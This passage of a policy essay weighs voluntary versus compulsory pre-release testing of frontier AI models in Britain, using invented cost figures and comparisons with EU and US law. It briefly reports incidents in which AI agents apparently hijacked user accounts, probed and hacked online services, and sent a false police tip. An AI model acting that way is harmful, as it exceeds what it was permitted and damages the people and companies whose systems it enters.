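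Finally, a rival may skip the test and launch first. No documented case shows a developer winning customers this way, but the possibility can still influence a company's decision. *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI. Mandatory checks would make its rivals wait too, so the request suits Anthropic's commercial interests as well as its stated concern for safety.

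### One decision, with invented figures

Suppose, using invented figures, that a test would delay a launch by three weeks and each week would cost the developer £20 million in lost profit, or £60 million in all. The testers have a 10 per cent chance of finding a serious flaw that the developer would otherwise miss. Finding it before launch would save the developer £300 million after the cost of repairs, so this chance is worth £30 million. Goodwill and credibility are worth another £10 million.

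The test is then worth £40 million and costs £60 million. If nobody penalises a refusal, the developer does better by refusing. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Value of the test | Expected penalty for refusing | Cost of delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £40m | £0 | £60m | Refuse |
| The test takes one week | £40m | £0 | £20m | Accept |
| The chance of finding a serious flaw is 20% | £70m | £0 | £60m | Accept |
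| Rivals also wait three weeks | £40m | £0 | £30m | Accept |
| A refusal carries a 10% chance of losing £100m | £40m | £10m | £60m | Refuse |
| A refusal carries a 50% chance of losing £100m | £40m | £50m | £60m | Accept |

The fourth row assumes that half the cost of delay comes from customers switching to rivals. If the rivals have to wait too, the developer keeps those customers and accepts the test even without a threat of punishment. Faster testing has a similar effect, and AISI could speed up testing somewhat on its own if developers gave it access earlier.

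A penalty reverses the decision only if the developer expects it to cost more than £20 million. Even with £100 million at stake, the developer will refuse if it thinks the chance of losing that money is below 20 per cent.

The £300 million includes only the developer's own losses. Suppose the same flaw would also cost other people £2 billion. Testing would save them £200 million on average, ten times the net cost to the developer, but the developer would still refuse if it considered only its own profit. This problem gets worse as accidents get larger, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover, so other people might have to bear much of the cost.

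### Who could penalise a refusal?

Banks in the City of London can enforce the Takeover Code because bidders need them, but Kershaw thinks other countries are unlikely to reproduce this arrangement, even for takeovers.

AI developers also depend on other companies, but as of late 2026 none of those companies appears to have refused a model because a government had not tested it.

| Possible gatekeeper | Do developers depend on it? | Could it refuse an untested model? | Does it have a reason to? |
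|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | Yes, unless they have enough data centres of their own | Yes, through their contracts | Weak, since several own stakes in developers or compete with them |
| Chip suppliers | Yes, particularly on Nvidia | Only by refusing later orders | Weak |
| Large business customers | Yes, as a group | Yes | Some, since AI agents can damage their systems |
| Government purchasers | Partly | Yes | Strong |
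| Insurers | Partly | They could refuse cover but not stop a launch | Yes, but they are retreating from AI risks in general |
| Investors | Yes | They could refuse new money | Mixed |

Cloud companies rent out the computers on which many developers train and run their models, and also sell access to those models. A cloud company could require a government test in its contracts, much as newspapers and poster companies require advertisers to follow the advertising code. But Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic.

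Suppose a cloud company owns a fifth of the developer in the example. Testing would leave the developer £20 million worse off, and the cloud company's share of that loss would be £4 million, so it would want the developer to refuse. The stake gives the cloud company a reason to worry about accidents, but relative to the size of the stake, that reason is no stronger than the developer's own.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also build models. If Google refused to host a competitor's untested model, the competitor could accuse it of abusing its market power. A bank that turns away a bidder usually has no such conflict of interest, because it is not bidding for the same company. An outside cloud company also could not easily put pressure on Google, because Google runs its own data centres. Microsoft and Amazon declined to sign an accord that had no penalties, so they seem unlikely to volunteer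 to punish others.

**Chip suppliers** have a similar problem with timing. Nvidia sells chips long before anyone knows whether a developer will submit a particular model for testing, and it can't easily take them back. It could refuse the next order, but it would lose a large sale and might drive the customer to another supplier. Nvidia does have influence. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support for the White House accord, according to Stan. That was much easier than refusing to supply a customer, because the accord had no penalties and, at first, no deadlines.

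**Business customers** have more to fear from an unsafe model. In *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros* (Tredger, 2026), Khetan Gajjar of the security company Mimecast points out that AI agents may have valid login details and direct access to a customer's systems. A large bank could refuse to buy any model that AISI had not tested, but it might then have to manage without the best model while its competitors used it. It would also struggle to apply the rule, because AISI sets no pass mark and does not always announce which models it has tested.

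Government purchasers could require tests for the models they buy without making testing compulsory for everyone. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could help set requirements for models in uses such as critical national infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which checks that testing bodies are competent, could certify British firms to run the tests. This is still a proposal. It would give developers a reason to satisfy the certified firms, but not necessarily to give AISI early access. A developer that earned little from the British government might also prefer losing the contract to being tested.

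Insurers helped to discipline American nuclear operators by charging better-run plants less. AI insurers have less reason to offer such a discount until they can show that tested models cause smaller losses, and many are withdrawing from AI coverage instead. A developer that accepts a test gains nothing from an insurer that excludes AI altogether. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to help create a proper insurance market for AI. Cyber insurers are also having to reconsider what counts as a hack when an AI agent is responsible, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026).

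Developers may also be able to manage without full insurance. Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, yet the company was still preparing to go public. Its prospectus also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover others' losses without limit. These indemnities give the company a financial reason to find flaws early, whatever its insurers think.

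**Investors** supply the enormous sums that developers spend on computing power. An investor that owns shares in only one developer has much the same incentives as that developer. A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies has more reason to want testing, because an AI accident could damage many of its other investments. The banks that manage a share sale could also ask about testing when they check the prospectus, which would be the closest parallel to a bank vouching for its client in a takeover. However, the banks would lose most of their leverage once the developer had sold the shares.

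Takeover banks are indispensable to bidders and also earn money from the rules. No kind of company in AI has both advantages. Developers can't easily do without cloud companies, but those companies earn little from safety tests. Firms that test and check AI systems would profit from stricter rules, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a projection that their market could reach $276 billion by 2030, but a developer can still launch a model without hiring one. Government purchasers could give these firms both advantages by refusing to buy a model until an approved firm had tested it.

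### Would developers police each other?

Developers might not need a gatekeeper if one company's accident hurt all of them. American nuclear operators created their own inspectorate, INPO, after Three Mile Island because they feared each other's mistakes.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that there are five developers and that an accident at one would cost each of the other four £100 million in lost sales and stricter regulation. If inspections cut the chance of that accident from 10 to 5 per cent a year, they would be worth £5 million a year to each of the four, or £20 million in total. If the inspections cost £12 million a year, the four would gain by sharing the bill, but none would gain by paying it alone. Developers will therefore fund such inspections only if the shared loss is large and they have some way of acting together.

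A series of incidents in 2026 partly tested them. Cameron (2026) reported in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that the agent that hacked into Hugging Face in July ran on some of OpenAI's most advanced models. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* that the agent had also accessed four other services.

In September it emerged that the trouble had started as early as May, when OpenAI's agents hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site (Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses*, 2026).

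Anthropic's models had also hacked into three companies. ABC News lists a much less serious case from July, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police.

The evidence on customers is thin, but it does not suggest that they abandoned AI agents. In October Tredger reported that businesses were as enthusiastic as before. Most of the people he quoted worked for security vendors, which benefit when customers are both worried about AI agents and eager to use them. Sales figures or cancelled contracts would be better evidence.

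After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI paused model testing for two weeks, paid for more AI systems to monitor its agents during tests and kept some of its largest planned training runs on hold, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). These delays were probably more expensive than a short government test would have been. But the hack had exposed a weakness in how OpenAI ran its own tests, which AISI might not have found by examining a model.

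OpenAI's rivals do not appear to have demanded the right to inspect it or threatened to cut it off. They may have expected to benefit from its embarrassment, since worried customers could switch to them. Anthropic's disclosure that its own models had done similar things made that benefit less likely. Whether an accident hurts the whole industry also depends on whom people blame. ABC News notes that some critics blamed security lapses at the companies concerned. Customers who agree may avoid only the careless company, but every developer loses if customers conclude that AI agents are dangerous in general.

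The White House accord was the clearest joint response. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, circulated a draft after discussing it with the House Speaker and Huang. The companies already had somebody to bring them together, as the City had the Bank of England, but they agreed only to supervise themselves.

In December they added deadlines, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

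These commitments are more specific than the September accord, but they are still voluntary and set no deadline for the audits. They also fall well short of INPO, where companies help inspect each other's plants. The published commitments do not give either OpenAI or Anthropic the right to see what the other's auditor finds.

It may be too early to expect more. The nuclear industry took about nine months to create INPO after Three Mile Island, and the companies set their deadlines less than five months after OpenAI's disclosure. The hacking incidents also did far less damage to the AI industry's business than a reactor meltdown does to the nuclear industry's. The external auditors could eventually become useful gatekeepers, but only if cloud companies, customers or insurers refuse to deal with a developer whose auditor reports a serious problem, and none of them has promised to.

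## Arguments over making testing compulsory

No cloud company, customer or insurer has promised to penalise a developer that refuses testing, so people who want refusal penalised have turned to Parliament. The most detailed British case for new law is *Guardrails for growth*, the November 2026 report of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The government shares many of the committee's worries but doubts that a national law would help.

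### What the Commons committee found

On 13 October the committee heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain that they had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee, which has members from three parties, agreed its report four weeks later.

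The committee concluded that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. At present, developers largely decide this themselves. Four of the ten gaps the committee found in Britain's arrangements directly concern testing.

One argument concerns the AI Security Institute's (AISI) access to models. AISI has no legal right to it, so a developer can withhold a model for its own reasons or, as in September 2026, because the American government asks it to.

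Another gap is independent verification of developers' safety claims. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, later told the prime minister that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Anthropic may have had good security reasons, but readers of the redacted version can't judge that. A law on verification would have to let some public body read the unredacted text.

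Britain also has no general duty to report AI incidents. OpenAI's agents hijacked accounts on Hugging Face in May 2026, but this became public only in September. That month Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about a later, larger Hugging Face hack. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting rules existed and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

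Finally, nobody in Britain has a specific power to halt the release of a dangerous model. Without that power, a developer could ignore a warning that came out of a compulsory test. Officials would also need access to models to know which ones to stop, so the committee was right to treat these gaps as connected.

Some of the other gaps it identifies concern harm that testing before release would miss. It recommends stronger controls on how developers train and use models internally, and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as those of open-weight models.

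The committee stresses that AISI "is not a regulator". It credits AISI's success to developers' cooperation and to skilled staff, and wants to protect both. Protecting that cooperation is a good reason to give any new legal powers to a separate body. A developer's engineers may be willing to show AISI how they broke their own safeguards, but they would be more guarded if the same officials could fine their employer. AISI also designs the tests, so if it decided which models could go on sale, it would be judging the quality of its own evidence.

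A new regulator would join many existing ones. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), complained that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but no single body coordinates them. It also thought developers were too free to pass legal liability on to the organisations that use their models.

The Commons committee concedes to its opponents that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. It therefore wants an international convention on AI safety as well as British law, and plans to study how Britain could secure the convention during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

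### From Starmer's bill to Burnham's principles

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that build the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he would make developers' voluntary agreements legally binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. But Keir Starmer's government kept postponing the bill to do this, and the plan lapsed.

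Narayan (2026), the minister for AI in Andy Burnham's government, told Byrne in a letter of 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He announced several security measures in a statement to Parliament on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The government would use AI more to find weaknesses in its own systems, after pilots in 18 departments had found and dealt with 1,352. It would also plan how to respond if AI agents caused serious harm.

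None of this obliged a developer to submit a model. Narayan described weeks of talks with developers and American officials to keep AISI's access, and said AISI was now testing the latest generation of models. He named only one, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back.

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes Narayan as promising to "legislate wherever necessary". He also told companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, though this was advice, since he had no power to stop them.

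A week later the government proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment was meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Ministers would write the detailed rules after consulting industry.

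Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the amendment much more broadly. Smith argued that if an energy company used an AI model, the developer could count as a critical supplier. Ministers could then inspect the developer, wherever it was based, require it to test its models and penalise it for refusing. Smith opposes the amendment and may be describing the most that ministers could do with it. A month later, the Commons committee still listed the lack of powers to obtain models as a problem, so its members apparently did not think the amendment had solved it.

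On 29 November, AISI wrote to Burnham warning, with heavy caveats, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham set out his own position to MPs the next day. He proposed four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent verification and using AI for good. Under his proposals, developers would report incidents rapidly, and independent experts might work inside their laboratories. He presented these ideas as the start of an international conversation before Britain's G20 presidency and did not announce a bill.

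The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, went further in a speech in Doha on 5 December. She called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before release, and compared this to safety checks on aircraft and medicines. According to Business Quarter, she also contrasted AISI's £80 million a year with worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion. But testing a model costs far less than building one, so the gap between those figures is a poor guide to how much money AISI needs.

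### Would a British law cost Britain access?

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the government's main argument against a law in a BBC interview the next day. He said that it was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, Press Association). He also warned that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*), which he said would be "counterproductive" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*).

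Business Quarter treats this as a rejection of compulsory testing, but Corbett and Faisal describe Reynolds as responding to calls for a law to slow AI down. His argument is much stronger against that kind of law, because an Act of Parliament can't slow down training in California. But an Act could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, as Britain does for foreign medicines.

Companies might still decide that the British market is not worth the trouble. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain relative to the United States. The figure for the European Union, which has an AI law, was 11 per cent.

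Britain had no law on frontier models, so the British delays that Smith blames on regulation must have been caused by other rules, such as data protection, or by ordinary commercial decisions. Even if the EU's AI law explained the whole difference between the EU and Britain, it would account for only four releases in every hundred. However, Britain might do worse than the EU with a similar law, because its market is smaller and developers would lose less by staying away.

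The September dispute offers Reynolds a better argument, although the reports of his interview don't mention it. If Britain had banned the sale of any model that AISI had not tested, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to defy the White House's request not to share new models with AISI or keep those models out of Britain. AISI lost its early access, but British customers could still buy models such as Claude Opus 5.5, which a ban could have prevented.

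The risk that companies will leave also depends on what the law demands. A duty to report serious incidents would give them little reason to go, because it would add little to what they already have to do in California and the EU. Google DeepMind, a leading developer, would also find it awkward to leave because its headquarters are in London, though it belongs to an American company.

### What American and European laws require

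The EU's AI Act of 2024 has its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. But the developer can do the evaluation itself.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to it. It can use this power if a developer's documents don't show whether it is obeying the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's timetable set August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

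A code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 goes further on outside testing. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators examine their riskiest models. A developer can skip this step if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and could not find suitable evaluators.

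Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the safety chapter, while Meta refused to sign any part of the code. The evaluators can be private companies, so the code gives AISI no right of access to any developer's model.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Its most extensive requirements apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they must also state publicly how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could meet this second requirement by saying so.

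New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, has similar disclosure rules but a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

| | Does it require an outside test? | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Can officials stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, but the Commission can carry out its own | Without undue delay | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Yes, with exceptions, for developers that sign | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Through the Act |
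| California's SB 53 | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | 72 hours | No |

None of these laws routinely gives a government body a model before its release. If Britain required developers to hand every frontier model to AISI, it would ask more of them than California, New York or the EU does, which gives some support to Reynolds's fear.

The American government has also moved towards compulsory reporting. On 9 October, its AI task force demanded reports of security incidents. A task force can't create a legal duty by announcing one, but American developers know from the export controls of June 2026 that their government has other ways to hurt them.

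### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Some developers want more law than their governments have offered. In a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require frontier developers to assess the risks of their models, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block a risky training run, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

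The waiting period would cover a developer's internal use of a model, which testing before release misses. It would also give evaluators more time than the 30-day maximum in the American order of June 2026.

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The phrase usually describes a regulator that ends up serving the companies it regulates. Sacks's suspicion has some basis in economics. Suppose, to use invented figures, that complying with a testing law costs every developer £20 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company earning £20 billion, but 20 per cent for one earning £100 million. The law would protect the large company from a small competitor even if everyone's motives were honest.

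The usual answer is to exempt small companies, and Amodei's plan is aimed at frontier developers. That helps most start-ups, but not a new company trying to reach the frontier, which would face the cost just as it became a serious competitor to Anthropic. Public funding for the tests would reduce this problem, as would thresholds based on what a model can do.

Because Anthropic has a commercial interest, the details of its plan deserve close examination. But that interest is a poor reason to reject outside testing, since Byrne's committee and the head of MI6 want something similar and have no models to sell. The plan would also delay Anthropic's own models.

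Voluntary testing is also vulnerable to capture. In her letter, Onwurah wrote that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had a clear conflict of interest because he was taking what she called a global lobbying role with Anthropic while continuing to chair ARIA, a public research agency. This dispute arose without a testing law. Few people understand frontier AI well, so the same people are likely to move between developers and the state whether testing is voluntary or compulsory.

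### Three possible designs

Britain could keep voluntary testing as it is. It could add a legal backstop, so that AISI would still ask developers for models, but if a developer refused or lied, AISI could refer it to an authority with the power to order access. Or Britain could create a statutory regulator and ban the sale of any frontier model the regulator had not cleared.

Opponents of compulsory testing argue that it would lead developers to share less. Developers now give testers more than a statute would probably list, such as early versions of models and internal security information. If the law set a minimum, a cautious lawyer might advise the company to hand over only that.

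The Takeover Panel's experience is mostly reassuring. After it gained legal powers under the Companies Act 2006, bidders and their banks kept consulting its staff. Kershaw, writing nine years after the Act, still described it as an informal regulator whose officers were in constant contact with advisers. The Panel did not ask a court to enforce a ruling until 2017, and in 2026 the bidder for Spire Healthcare accepted tight restrictions without contesting them.

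However, the Panel's new powers did not make dishonest people open, as the Rangers and MWB cases showed. The banks also had future fees to protect, which AI developers don't. The Panel is therefore good evidence that legal powers need not destroy cooperation, but weaker evidence that AISI would keep as much cooperation with such powers.

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) still settles cases informally, decades after it gained a legal backstop in 1988. The backstop helps it stop misleading advertisements but doesn't help it obtain evidence. The ASA relies instead on its rule that advertisers lose a case if they can't prove their claims.

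A testing law could borrow that rule. If a developer refused to show that its safeguards worked, the authority could assume that they didn't. This would be easier to enforce than a search of a developer's computers in San Francisco. The Commons committee's complaint that developers need not produce safety evidence before release also supports putting the burden of proof on them.

How much developers share will also depend on what the law punishes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer could show AISI an early version of a model. AISI has a 20 per cent chance of finding a flaw, and finding it early would save the developer £10 million, so sharing is worth an expected £2 million. If the developer were also fined £50 million for any flaw AISI found, the expected fine would be £10 million, and the developer would keep the early version to itself. If the law fined developers only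 for refusing to share or for lying, the developer would still gain £2 million by cooperating.

American aviation uses this principle for near misses. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. A pilot who reports an accidental breach within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the breach involved a crime or an accident. Narayan's plan to collect reports of near misses in AI will probably need a similar promise, because near misses leave few victims to complain.

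But a law would be pointless if bad findings never led to action. If AISI found that a model could help somebody build a biological weapon, it would have to tell an authority that could stop the release. Nuclear operators in the United States have let INPO's inspectors in for decades, even though INPO reports serious problems to the federal regulator. AISI could likewise keep routine findings between itself and the developer and refer only the worst.

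### Can a statute keep up?

The other main objection is that a statute would lock in testing methods that change every few months. A model first took over AISI's simulated network The Last Ones in April 2026, and by December AISI had built a harder network and a model had beaten that too. An Act passed that spring naming The Last Ones as the official test would have been out of date by the end of the year.

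Computing thresholds can become outdated in the same way. As training methods improve, a developer can build an equally dangerous model with less computation and stay below the threshold. The EU lets the Commission change its threshold without new legislation. In California, officials must recommend changes each year, but only the legislature can make them.

An Act of Parliament does not have to describe any tests. The Companies Act 2006 requires the Takeover Panel to make rules on bids but leaves most of their content to the Panel, which banned most break fees in 2011 without new legislation. A testing law could similarly guarantee AISI access to a near-final model and enough time to examine it, and let AISI choose the tests. The objection is therefore strong only if the statute is badly drafted, and a short one would largely avoid it.

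Even rules outside a statute can be slow to write. The EU's code of practice took more than nine months because about a thousand people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part. AISI would do better to publish the purpose of its tests and change the tests whenever it needed to.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the less Parliament puts in the Act, the more it leaves to officials. Smith complained that the amendment to the cyber bill gave ministers very broad discretion and came too late for proper scrutiny. Parliament could limit the danger by listing in the Act what officials may demand, requiring them to give reasons and letting developers appeal quickly to a specialist tribunal. Takeover bidders can already make a similar appeal through the Panel's appeals process.

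| | Voluntary testing alone | Voluntary testing with a legal backstop | Statutory regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if a developer refuses? | It can launch anyway | An authority can order access | It cannot sell the model in Britain |
| Would developers share less? | No, but they can stop at any time | Probably not much, if the law punishes only refusal and lying | Probably, because every finding could affect the launch |
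| Can testers change their methods quickly? | Yes | Yes | Only if the Act leaves the methods to them |
| Could Britain lose access to models? | Unlikely | Possible in a serious dispute | Most likely |

The backstop looks like the best of the three. It would leave AISI's ordinary work unchanged while giving developers a reason not to refuse testing. A full regulator would be better at stopping a dangerous model, but it would have to approve every launch, including many that worried nobody, and each approval could delay a release. The authority behind the backstop could also have an emergency power to halt a release, which would fill the gap the committee identified without requiring a licence for every model.

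A backstop would still expose Britain to the risk that Reynolds described. If the White House again told American developers not to share a model, a British order to share it would force them to choose which government to obey. Parliament could reduce the risk by starting with models that government departments and essential services use. A developer that refused would then lose some British contracts, but ordinary customers would keep their access. Parliament could build on the cyber bill, which already covers many of these services.

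The authority would also need some discretion to suspend an order during a diplomatic dispute, but it would have to use that discretion rarely. Newspaper publishers saw ministers back away from repeated threats of legislation. If developers likewise saw the authority give way each time Washington objected, they would have little reason to fear it.
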